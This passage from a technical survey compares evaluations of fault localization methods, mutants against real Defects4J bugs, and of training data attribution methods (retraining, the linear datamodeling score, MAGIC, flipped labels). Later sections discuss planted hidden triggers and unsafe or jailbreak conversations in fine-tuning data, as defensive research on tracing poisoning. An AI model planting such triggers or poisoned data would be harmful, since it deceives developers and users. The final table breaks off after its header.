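The other coverage-based formulas also become equivalent when only one test fails. Every statement the failing test runs has ef = 1 and nf = 0, so all five formulas rank these statements by how few passing tests run them. Bugs that only one test exposes are common in Defects4J. Just, Jalali and colleagues, in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 of its bugs and found that exactly one test in the developers' suite exposed the bug in 80 per cent of cases. The choice of formula makes no difference to a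 programmer who has only one failing test, so a benchmark made of such bugs can't show which formula is best.

Artificial faults make many more tests fail than real faults do. In the Closure compiler, an artificial fault made 100 tests fail on average and a real fault only 3. In Mockito, a testing library, the averages were 32 and 3. The technical report by Pearson and colleagues describes the numbers of tests for the two kinds of fault as similar, but this is true only of the passing tests. The difference in failing tests is probably because the existing tests had missed the real bug and the developers then added a test to expose it, whereas a mutant in the same statement breaks code that many of the existing tests rely on. The 2017 comparison therefore changed both the kind of fault and the amount of evidence available to each method.

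Sample size might also explain why differences were significant on the artificial faults but not on the real ones, since there were almost ten times as many artificial faults. To check this, Pearson and colleagues averaged the scores of the artificial faults that matched each real fault, so that both sets had the same number of data points. Seven of the ten differences on artificial faults remained significant, so sample size can't explain everything.

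The other three were no longer significant. They included Op2 over Ochiai and Metallaxis over Ochiai, the only two claims that changed from upheld on artificial faults to reversed on real ones. So with equal samples, and with any one faulty statement counting as a success, no claim was significantly right on artificial faults and significantly wrong on real ones. One claim, Op2 over Tarantula, did reverse in this way when the programmer had to find half or all of the faulty statements.

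Also, with only seven methods, tau would have to reach about 0.7 to differ significantly from zero, so the test could miss even fairly strong agreement between the two orderings.

Other results in the technical report support the original conclusion better. Pearson and colleagues compared each method's score on a real fault with its average score on artificial faults in the same statements. The rank correlations ranged from 0.16 for MUSE to 0.45 for Tarantula and Barinel, so scores on the artificial faults predicted scores on the real ones poorly. Metallaxis also did badly on single-line real faults, which are the most like mutants. Its mean EXAM score was 0.115 on those faults, compared with 0.052 on the matching artificial faults.

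The study therefore provides strong evidence that testing on mutants overstates how well MUSE works, since MUSE did worse on real faults by every measure. It also provides good evidence that testing on mutants fails to reveal the very bad rankings that Metallaxis occasionally gives to real bugs. It provides much less evidence about the coverage-based formulas, whose differences were negligible in size on real faults and at most small on artificial ones.

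### The case for artificial faults

Earlier research had found mutants to be good substitutes for real faults for judging test suites. Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used Space, a 5,905-line European Space Agency program with 38 known real faults. They drew 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each and measured the share of mutants and of real faults each suite detected. The median suite detected 75 per cent of the mutants and 76 per cent of the real faults.

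Andrews and colleagues got a very different result when they repeated the experiment on seven small programs, each with between 7 and 41 hand-seeded faults. The median suite detected between 91 and 99 per cent of the mutants, depending on the program, but less than 70 per cent of the hand-seeded faults in most of the programs. The people who assembled those faults had thrown out about 38 per cent of the original suggestions as too easy to detect and another 18 per cent as too hard. Artificial faults can therefore be harder to detect than real ones if their makers select them for difficulty.

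Just and colleagues had much more data: 357 real faults, 230,000 mutants and more than 35,000 automatically generated test suites. They counted a real fault as coupled to mutants if the test that exposed it also detected at least one mutant that the rest of the suite had missed. This was true of 73 per cent of the real faults. Better mutation tools could probably have imitated another 10 per cent. The remaining 17 per cent had no counterpart among mutants, mostly because the developers had rewritten an algorithm or deleted code. Generated suites that detected more mutants were also more likely to detect the real fault.

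*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of the correlation between mutant detection and real fault detection comes from the size of the test suites. A suite with more tests detects more mutants and more real faults, so the two numbers rise together even if mutants don't resemble real faults. With suites of random size, most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

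Mutants were still useful for improving a test suite. Where the benefit was significant, the 10 per cent of suites that detected the most mutants were more likely to find the real fault than other suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points in Defects4J and 46 in CoREBench, a collection of bugs in C programs. Papadakis and colleagues also used the Ochiai coefficient to measure how closely the tests that detected a mutant matched those that detected the real fault. For half the real faults, at least one mutant scored 0.9 or more, but only about 1 per cent of all mutants scored above 0.5.

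Even a strong correlation between catching mutants and catching real bugs would not justify using mutants to compare fault localization methods. The correlation would be enough for a developer judging test suites, and it may arise because a thorough suite runs more of the code and checks the results more carefully. A fair comparison of localization methods also requires that the artificial faults don't favour one method over another, and a test's ability to detect a fault doesn't show whether they do.

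Just and colleagues found that 73 per cent of real faults in Defects4J were coupled to mutants, but Pearson and colleagues found that a single mutant could undo almost none of them. A mutant can therefore behave much like a real bug under a test suite and still be much easier for MUSE to find. Just and colleagues warned that it was unclear whether fault localization methods tested on mutants would do as well on real faults. Pearson and colleagues also cite a study of five tools that look for bugs without running the program, in which average accuracy was 46 per cent on artificial bugs and 20 per cent on real ones.

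In *Locating Faults with Program Slicing*, Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues (2021) found that a combination of two methods worked best for both real and artificial faults. They compared 18 coverage-based formulas with dynamic slicing, in which the programmer starts from the wrong output and works backwards through the statements that affected it. They used 457 bugs in 46 C programs. For programs with a single fault, a programmer using slicing would have to read an average of 40 lines before finding it, compared with 51 for the best formulas. In the combined strategy, which did better than either method alone, the programmer looks at no more than the top five statements from a formula and then switches to slicing.

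This doesn't contradict the 2017 study, because Pearson and colleagues had cautioned that their results might not apply to slicing. It also fits the explanation based on reversible mutants. Neither slicing nor a coverage formula tries changes to the program, so neither gains an advantage when a small change would undo the bug. Seeded and real bugs may still differ in other ways that matter.

### Problems with real bugs

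The answer key for real bugs depends on choices by the people who assemble the benchmark. About 30 per cent of the fixes in Defects4J only add code, so the faulty program contains no wrong statement for a method to find. The benchmark's users have to decide which existing statement counts as the right answer. The natural choice is where the developers inserted the new code, but other places may work just as well. To fix one bug in the Closure compiler, the developers added a missing check after two existing ones, but they could equally have put it before or between them.

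Pearson and colleagues checked every such bug by hand and accepted any place where the missing code could have gone. Otherwise, a method that pointed to a valid place for the fix would have counted as a failure. They also accepted the last statement of a block when the new code belonged just after it, since most methods never rank the closing bracket. According to Pearson and colleagues, earlier researchers had not reported how they handled missing code, or whether they had noticed the problem.

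The bugs in such a collection are also not a random sample of the mistakes programmers make. To build the set of 357, Just and colleagues began with 1,179 code changes that developers had marked as bug fixes. Of these, 836 had versions that would compile, 437 of those contained a bug that a test could reproduce, and 357 of those had a fix that the researchers could separate from unrelated changes. The 2017 comparison then excluded nine bugs whose fixes only deleted code, because there was nothing left in the fixed program to mutate. It also excluded 28 bugs that had no usable mutants and 48 that took too long to analyze.

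Some benchmarks mix real and artificial faults, which can hide a difference between them. Pearson and colleagues list one earlier comparison that used 859 artificial faults and 12 real ones. A method could miss every real fault in such a set and still come first overall. Soremekun and colleagues used a more balanced set of 295 real faults, 74 artificial faults planted singly, and 88 programs with several planted faults each, but readers still need separate results for each kind.

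Language models raise a further problem for collections like Defects4J. A coverage formula uses only the test results, whereas a language model may have been trained on the bug it is asked to find, along with the fix. The programs in Defects4J are open source and their repair histories are public, so a good score could reflect memory rather than an ability to find faults. Researchers can reduce this risk by using bugs that developers fixed after the model's training data was collected. They can also plant new faults that weren't in the training data, but then they have to check that their way of planting faults doesn't favour one of the methods under test.

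## Removing data and retraining as the reference

A retraining test works on an ordinary training set with no planted data, so it avoids the risk that the way data is planted favours one attribution method. According to *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), full retraining corresponds to the ground-truth definition of influence. On this view, a document contributed to an answer only if the answer would have been different without it, and a record of which documents were planted or a reader's judgement is at best a guess about whether it would have been. Park and colleagues likewise hold that an attribution method is useful to the extent that it predicts how a model trained on other data would behave. They distrust side tasks such as finding mislabelled examples, because the results may depend too heavily on the details of the task.

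*Prototype Language Models* (2026) disputes that retraining is the only ground truth. Someone explaining one finished model can reasonably ask which internal components produced an answer and which training examples share those components, and can check by changing the components directly. But this won't help a developer who plans to delete data, because the next model will come from a new training run.

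### Noise between training runs

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the change in loss from leaving out one example can be distinguished from random variation between runs. They used two training sets small enough to remove every image in turn, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a small network ten times with each image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run.

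For every pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the removal had no effect. Researchers usually call an effect significant when the p-value is below 0.05. These are the averages over all pairs:

| What varied between runs | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Order of the training examples | 0.025 | 0.487 |

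The effect of a typical image therefore could not be distinguished from noise, except for the digits when all runs began from the same weights. That exception disappeared with a more complex network, a vision transformer, for which the average rose from 0.025 to 0.786.

The test may be too strict, because the average of 0.692 is higher than the 0.5 a well-calibrated test would give if removals had no effect. The likely reason is that its noise estimate includes differences between models with different starting weights, even though each set of starting weights was used both with and without the image. Comparing only runs with the same starting weights would detect smaller effects.

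A small effect takes many training runs to measure. Suppose that removing a document raises the loss by 0.01, while the loss varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two averages of R runs each has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/R). To bring this down to 0.005, half the size of the effect, the experimenter needs 200 runs with the document and 200 without it. Measuring an effect half as large with the same relative precision takes four times as many runs.

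Nguyen and colleagues also found that attribution scores can vary less between training runs than the removal effects they estimate. On the digits with varying starting weights, the cosine version of gradient similarity had an average p-value of 0.003, compared with 0.331 for retraining. The average scores of the gradient methods they tested there did not correlate with the average effects of removal. They recommend testing methods only on the rare pairs whose effect is stable across runs. Their datasets were tiny, but removing one example from millions should usually have an even smaller effect.

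### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect that is easier to measure. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, uses this in five steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, such as half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset and measure the behaviour.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction.
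4. Rank the subsets by prediction and by measured behaviour, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other queries, using the same trained models, and average the results.

For m subsets without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The correlation is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 trained models are enough in practice. The same models can test any number of methods.

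Suppose the rest of the training data stays the same and a method gives the four Veldania documents their exact leave-one-out scores: 0.01 for A, 0.01 for B, 0.30 for C and 0 for D. The experimenter keeps two of these documents at a time and happens to draw the four subsets below. The measured probabilities of "Orsk" are invented, but they fit the figures given earlier.

| Documents kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Measured probability | Measured rank | d² |
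|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.31 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 0.30 | 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0.02 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 | 1 |
| B and D | 0.01 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so the LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Most of that total comes from the subset of C and D, which contains neither of the documents that state the fact. A second method that scored A, B, C and D at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0 would get an LDS of 0.8, although its scores for A and B are far from the effect of removing either one alone. Four subsets are too few for a real test, since a random ranking would match the measured order perfectly one time in 24.

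### Additive effects and random subsets

The exact leave-one-out scores did badly because step 3 adds up the separate effects, even though A and B can replace each other. Park and colleagues chose a sum because most attribution methods already assume that effects add up.

The LDS also relies on random subsets resembling the removals a user cares about. Suppose ten documents state the same fact and any one of them is enough to teach it. A random half of the training set leaves out all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, so an experimenter with 300 subsets would probably never train a model that lacked the fact. The LDS would then barely measure whether a method can find all ten. Yu and colleagues found that redundant documents are also a problem in planted tests.

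A developer usually wants to remove the documents that an attribution method ranks as most influential, which is a very different intervention from removing a random set. Quirke and colleagues tried both on a 7-billion-parameter language model that they had further trained on biosecurity text. Leaving out the 10 per cent of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 per cent.

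Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025) report both kinds of test for DAUNCE, a method that trains many slightly altered models and checks whether the losses on a training example and on the query rise and fall together. They measured its LDS on an image classifier, and for language models they removed the top-ranked examples in growing numbers and retrained. On an instruction-following test, DAUNCE was slightly worse than LoGra, a method that uses compressed gradients, when they removed 5,000 of 20,000 examples, but clearly better when they removed more. So the choice between two methods can depend on how much data the user means to delete. Because they measured the LDS on a different model, these results can't show whether the LDS would have predicted the outcome of the targeted removals.

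### How noise lowers the score

Noise between runs affects the LDS as well. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that it pulls the correlation towards zero. Let λ be the variance that comes from training noise divided by the variance that comes from the choice of subset. If the experimenter averages R runs per subset, then for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation

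measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

The rank correlation behaves almost identically in their experiments. They estimated λ for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, for the language model BERT on a task of matching questions with answers, and for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. The last two columns apply the formula to a method with a true correlation of 1:

| Training task | Median λ | Highest correlation, one run per subset | Highest correlation, five runs |
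|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A perfect method would therefore get a mediocre correlation on the image task if the experimenter trained only once per subset. The noise reduces every method's correlation by the same factor, so methods can still be compared without bias on the same trained models. But scores are hard to compare between papers that used different numbers of training runs per subset.

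Adding more subsets doesn't remove this bias. Vary and colleagues instead train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between the runs, and correct for it. Two runs per subset reproduced the standard five-run score with a fifth to a half of the usual training. They also correct a second bias, which comes from using few subsets. On the image task, 32 subsets with this correction gave as accurate an estimate as 96 without it.

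### MAGIC and the single model

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) instead eliminates the noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that training on the same data always gives the same model. It then predicts how this specific model would have turned out with different data, whereas most earlier work predicts the average over many possible runs.

MAGIC gives each training example an adjustable weight, normally 1, where 0 means the example is removed. It saves states from the training run, then works backwards from the final behaviour through every training step, adding up how a slight change in each example's weight would have altered that behaviour. This gives the exact influence function for that run, without approximating the Hessian. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it still adds up their individual effects.

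When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1 per cent of the training data from an image classifier, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 and existing methods about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97 while existing methods did no better than guessing. Quirke and colleagues got a similar result with their own implementation, using 50 queries and 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.98, compared with 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC, and 0.18 for TrackStar, which compresses gradients to save storage.

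These results show that the influence function can be accurate in a neural network, and that much of the error in other methods comes from how they approximate it. The other methods may also have scored lower partly because they weren't built to predict one particular run. MAGIC's scores fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent, because a sum of small effects predicts a large change less accurately.

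For one query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, which for the image classifier meant 15 minutes on a single graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for one query, but their total computation hardly rises with more queries. MAGIC has to repeat its work for every new query, so 1,000 queries would take as much computation as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

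MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

### Three choices that define an influence

MAGIC and TRAK aim at different quantities, so a disagreement between them doesn't by itself show that either has made a mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, generalise this point. They argue that "the influence of a training example" has no definite meaning until the researcher has specified three things:

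- the behaviour, such as the loss on the query or the model's raw score for the right answer
- the intervention, such as removing the example or giving it extra weight
- the training process that turns the changed data into a changed model, such as full retraining or a single further step

Influence is then the expected difference in the behaviour between the changed model and the actual one. Two exact methods can disagree if their specifications differ, so a disagreement shows that at least one method is inaccurate only when both have the same specification.

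Li and colleagues tested this on a form of logistic regression that has a single best solution, so they could compute influence almost exactly. They trained it to classify clothing using 20,000 pictures from the FashionMNIST dataset, then ranked 1,000 of those pictures by influence for each of 1,000 queries. They changed one of the three choices at a time and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is about 0 for unrelated orders.

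| Choice changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss; margin over all other classes combined | 1.00 |
| Behaviour | Loss; margin over the strongest other class | 0.75 |
| Behaviour | Loss; raw score for the right class | 0.41 |
| Intervention | Removal; extra weight of 0.00001 | 0.98 |
| Intervention | Removal; extra weight of 0.1 | 0.77 |
| Process | One training step; five steps | 0.96 |
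| Process | One training step; inverse-Hessian response | 0.04 |

The first comparison gives identical rankings because the loss always falls when the margin over the other classes combined rises. The raw score for the right class can behave differently. Suppose the right class is "shirt", and a training picture raises its score from 5 to 6 but also raises the score for "coat" from 4 to 6. The right class now has a higher score, but the model rates the two classes as equally likely. Li and colleagues found that the choice of behaviour also mattered greatly when they planted hidden triggers in a language model's training data.

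The results for the intervention are a concern mainly when the change in weight is large. If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 pictures, removing one changes its weight by 0.00005. Extra weights near that size gave almost the same ranking as removal, with a tau of 0.98 at 0.00001 and 0.96 at 0.0001. Agreement fell to 0.77 only when a single picture counted as much as about 2,000 ordinary ones.

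The last row in effect compares gradient similarity with the influence function. Their rankings were almost unrelated, even in this simple model. They agreed more at the top, where 38 per cent of the pictures in one method's top 5 per cent were also in the other's, against 5 per cent expected by chance. Neither process is full retraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much retraining from scratch would differ from either.

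Under this framework, a method is still unsuitable if it measures the effect of a different intervention or process from the one the developer cares about. A developer who intends to delete a group of documents and retrain has already chosen both, so a ranking that is exact for a single training step may be useless to them. The experiment does show that agreement between methods is not a test of accuracy.

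### Known origin, score and effect in one experiment

Few studies use both planted data and retraining as references for the same training set. Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) did so in *From Behavior to Provenance*. They trained a tabular foundation model on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. This kind of model learns from many small tables and can then make predictions on a new table without further training. The generator recorded how it had made each task, including whether the task contained missing values or a shortcut (a misleading correlation that a model could exploit).

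Every task had a known origin and a score from each attribution method, and was included in the removal experiments. Bouadi and colleagues removed chosen tasks, retrained the model from scratch for the same number of steps, and tested it on 22 real datasets. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

Removing the 5 per cent of tasks that the influence function ranked highest lowered the ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5 per cent lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random sets, and removing the lowest-ranked 5 per cent raised it by 0.003. Removing the top 10 per cent lowered it by 0.012, no more than removing the top 5 per cent did. The next 250 tasks in the ranking apparently added nothing, which is hard to reconcile with additive effects, though the noise is large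 enough to hide a small contribution.

They compared four methods in this way. In the table, the extra fall is the drop in ROC-AUC after removing top-ranked tasks minus the drop after removing random ones. The last column compares the share of shortcut tasks in each method's top 5 per cent with their share of all tasks, when the method was attributing the model's performance on data with shortcuts.

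| Method | Extra fall, all tasks (10% removed) | Extra fall, shortcut tasks only | Shortcut tasks in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60 times |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81 times |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10 times |
| Representation similarity | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00 times |

TracIn was best at finding tasks with the right origin, while the influence function was best at finding tasks whose removal did damage. Bouadi and colleagues conclude that knowing a task's origin does not establish its causal effect. Two tasks that contain a shortcut can have very different effects on the model, even though they have the same label in the answer key for the planted faults.

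They give no overall rate at which origin, score and effect agree, but the table allows a rough comparison. The four methods form six pairs, and the two shortcut columns rank five of those pairs in the same order. The exception is TracIn and the influence function. The difference behind that reversal is only 0.007 in ROC-AUC, and neither figure has an error range, so it is weak evidence that the two references favour different methods.

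The gap is clearer for individual tasks. Across the full ranking, the scores separated tasks of the matching origin from the rest with a ROC-AUC of only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The influence function would have scored barely better than guessing on a benchmark that used origin as ground truth, although the tasks it ranked highest mattered more than random ones.

### Cost, and good predictions with the wrong documents

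Vary and colleagues say that the LDS takes so much compute that it can only be used at small scales. The language models in the experiments above had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated only the last stage of training, on a comparatively small dataset. Developers are unlikely to train a leading model from scratch 100 times to check a ranking.

Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less compute. *Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* relies mainly on a tail-patch score, which measures how the output changes after the finished model is trained a little further on the top-ranked examples. The paper checks this score against full retraining on only four test samples. In Li and colleagues' terms, the substitute changes both the intervention and the process, since it adds data to a finished model instead of removing data before training. For models too large to retrain,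 Quirke and colleagues provide a set of invented facts and test whether a method retrieves the documents that imply them, which again relies on planted data.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that a method puts the right documents at the top. Suppose ten documents each raise the measured behaviour by 1 unit, and of 10,000 others, half raise it by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1. Across random halves of the training set, each document adds variance to the outcome in proportion to the square of its effect. The weak documents together therefore add ten times as much variance as the strong ones (10,000 × 0.1² = 100, compared with 10 × 1² = 10).

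A method that scores all the weak documents correctly and gives the ten strong ones a score of zero would have a correlation of √(100/110), or about 0.95. A method that finds exactly the ten strong documents and gives everything else zero would have a correlation of √(10/110), or about 0.30. The LDS would therefore be much higher for the first method. That is the right ranking for predicting the effect of random changes to the data, but a developer looking for the documents most responsible for the behaviour would need the second method.

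*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows theoretically that treating the network as a simple linear model, as TRAK does, introduces substantial error into the scores but still lets the method distinguish highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can destroy that ability. The proof covers models with fewer parameters than training examples, a condition that many fine-tuned language models don't meet.

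## Wrong labels, harmful examples and hidden triggers planted in a training set

Planting examples takes far less compute than repeated retraining. But planted examples may stand out for reasons unrelated to their effect on the model, and a method can then find them by a shortcut, without measuring that effect. Researchers have planted wrong labels, harmful text and hidden triggers, and each has its own shortcuts.

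### Flipped labels and self-influence

The oldest of these tests uses wrong labels. Koh and Liang included it in their 2017 paper. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues used it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) to compare TracIn with earlier methods. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, relabelled 10 per cent of the training images with the wrong class that had scored highest for each image, and trained again. Test accuracy fell from 93.4 to 87.0 per cent.

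They then ranked the images by self-influence, which is a training example's estimated effect on the loss on that same example. The first 20 per cent of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels. For influence functions and a third method, representer points, the figure was below 50 per cent, and for a random ranking it would be 20 per cent.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that self-influence finds wrong labels because they are unusual. An ordinary picture of a cat resembles many others in the training set, so the model would probably classify it correctly without having seen it. If the picture is labeled "dog", few other examples support that label, so the loss on the picture depends heavily on whether the model trained on it.

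In TracIn's case the calculation is simple. The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence is the size of the example's gradient, added up over the checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, Pruthi and colleagues used only the last layer of the network, where the squared length is

‖h‖² × Σ (p_c − y_c)²

Here h is the list of activations entering the layer, p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Suppose the model gives a picture probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.05 for frog. With the label "cat", the sum is 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.015. With the label "dog", it is 0.81 + 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 1.715, more than 100 times as large. The loss also rises, from 0.11 to 3.00, so ranking the examples by loss would find the wrong label too.

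Self-influence also doesn't depend on the query, so a developer who wants to know why the model called a particular cat a dog would get the same list as one investigating a frog. It is therefore a target-free control, a ranking made without reference to the behaviour under study, yet it scores highly on the label-flip test. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that there may be ways to find wrong labels without any notion of influence.

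A ranking by loss would have to use checkpoints from the middle of training. By the end, the CIFAR-10 network predicted the given label for 99.6 per cent of its training images, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels and its loss on them must have been low. TracIn uses earlier checkpoints, while the other two methods use only the finished model, which may explain part of TracIn's lead.

Self-influence does work for cleaning data with real errors. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, applied it to MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, without changing any labels. They judged 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. They prefer self-influence to plain loss on theoretical grounds but did not compare the two.

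### The penalty on examples the model predicts well

A preference for high-loss examples helps in the label-flip test but can do harm elsewhere. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, argue that many attribution methods have a "low-loss penalty". These methods multiply by the training example's gradient, which shrinks as the model becomes confident of the example's label. In a two-class problem, an example whose label the model predicts with probability 0.99 has last-layer errors 50 times smaller than one whose label it predicts with probability 0.50. If the two examples have the same activations, the first one's score is 50 times smaller for every query. But the model may be confident because it has learned from that example.

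Hammoudeh and Lowd added 150 handwritten zeros to 10,000 other training images and trained a classifier to separate frogs from a class that contained both aeroplanes and zeros. When the query was a new handwritten zero, the training zeros were the obvious source of the answer, but existing attribution methods consistently failed to rank them highly. Digits look nothing like photographs, so the network probably learned them quickly and then had almost no loss on them.

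Their correction, renormalisation, rescales the scores to remove this penalty. The cosine version of gradient similarity has a similar effect. Over 30 trials, every corrected method did better than its original version, with an AUPRC up to 25 times as high. In their tests on poisoned training sets, the best corrected method often found all the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites a warning from 2020 that outliers with very large gradients get scores that are too high. This bias can therefore help a method find flipped labels but make it miss planted examples that the model has learned easily.

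### Wrong labels traced from a chosen behaviour

The label-flip test comes closer to real attribution if it measures each training example's influence on a fixed behaviour instead of its self-influence. Li and colleagues, whose framework for defining influence appeared in the previous section, gave wrong labels to a random 20 per cent of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier on the full set. They kept another 5,000 correctly labelled images as a trusted set and ranked the training images by how much each appeared to harm predictions on it. The table gives the AUPRC for three ways of measuring those predictions.

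| Method | Loss | Raw score for the right class | Margin over the strongest wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| LiSSA (an influence function) | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Representation similarity scored 0.22, barely better than the 0.20 of a random ranking, because a wrong label doesn't change the picture. The best measure of behaviour varied by method. TracIn had the highest result in the table when behaviour was measured by the raw score, but a comparison that used only the loss would have put it last of the three.

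Li and colleagues also removed the top 10 per cent of each ranking and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the raw score and by 1.1 points when it used the loss. Differences of a point or two could be noise, since removing a random 1 per cent of the images lowered accuracy by 2.6 points while removing a random 10 per cent lowered it by only 1.7. The baselines did not include a ranking by each image's own loss, so it's unclear whether any of the methods would have beaten it.

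A second experiment makes the shortcut harder to use. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on 5,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice school science questions with written explanations. They gave 500 examples a wrong answer and another 500 an explanation from a different question. They scored the rankings separately for each group, counting the other group as clean. A random ranking would score about 0.1.

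The attribution methods found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94 when the behaviour was the model's choice of answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The pattern was reversed for the swapped explanations, which gradient similarity found with an AUPRC of 0.60 using the explanation loss and 0.24 using the answer margin. A target-free ranking would give the same list for both behaviours. But ranking the training examples once by their own loss on the answer alone, and again by their own loss on the explanation alone, might separate the two groups just as well.

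### Harmful examples among harmless ones

Jiao and colleagues planted unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned language models on the mixture. They ran separate tests with 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-response and 70 from JailbreakBench. In each test, they averaged every training example's attribution score over 10 to 30 queries, which were other unsafe prompts and replies from the same dataset.

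A second version of the test added between 66 and 121 refusals to each training set. Their prompts are much like those of the unsafe examples, but the replies politely decline to help. The answer key lists them as harmless. A method that traces effects should rank them low, since training on refusals ought to make unsafe replies less likely.

This table gives the average AUPRC over the three datasets. A random ranking would score about 0.01.

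| Method | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, refusals added | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Gradient similarity (dot product) | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| EK-FAC | 0.57 | 0.31 | not run | not run |

LESS is a cosine method that adjusts the gradients to reflect how the optimiser would use them in training, then compresses them. Every method in the table did worse once the refusals were present, but safety classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise unsafe text, hardly changed. WildGuard fell from 0.83 to 0.82 and Llama Guard 3 from 0.78 to 0.77.

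The JailbreakBench results suggest that the attribution methods were detecting the style of the prompts and couldn't distinguish harmful replies from refusals. On Pythia-1B, all the gradient methods scored between 0.999 and 1.000 before Jiao and colleagues added 100 refusals, and between 0.37 and 0.48 afterwards. A method that ranked the 70 unsafe examples and the 100 refusals above everything else, in random order, would score about 0.43 on average. Without the refusals, the same method would score close to 1.

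Another shortcut comes from the queries, which were drawn from the same datasets as the planted examples and so had similar wording. When Jiao and colleagues instead used unsafe replies written by Pythia-1B, the gradient methods fell to chance on two of the three datasets. On JailbreakBench, for example, their scores fell from about 1.0 to below 0.01. Jiao and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients and use replies from the datasets in their main test. But a developer investigating a bad output has only the model's reply to work from, so the main test is easier than the real task.

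A safety classifier uses only the text of each example, not the trained model, so it can't show which examples caused a behaviour. It is still the better tool for a developer who only wants to remove unsafe text. Attribution would be more useful for harmful behaviour that comes from innocent-looking examples, which this test doesn't contain.

The planted examples also had a fairly small effect in some cases. Jiao and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the models' replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted the share that received a 5. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

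| Unsafe examples from | Trained on harmless chats only | Unsafe examples added | LESS's top 30 removed | WildGuard's top 30 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
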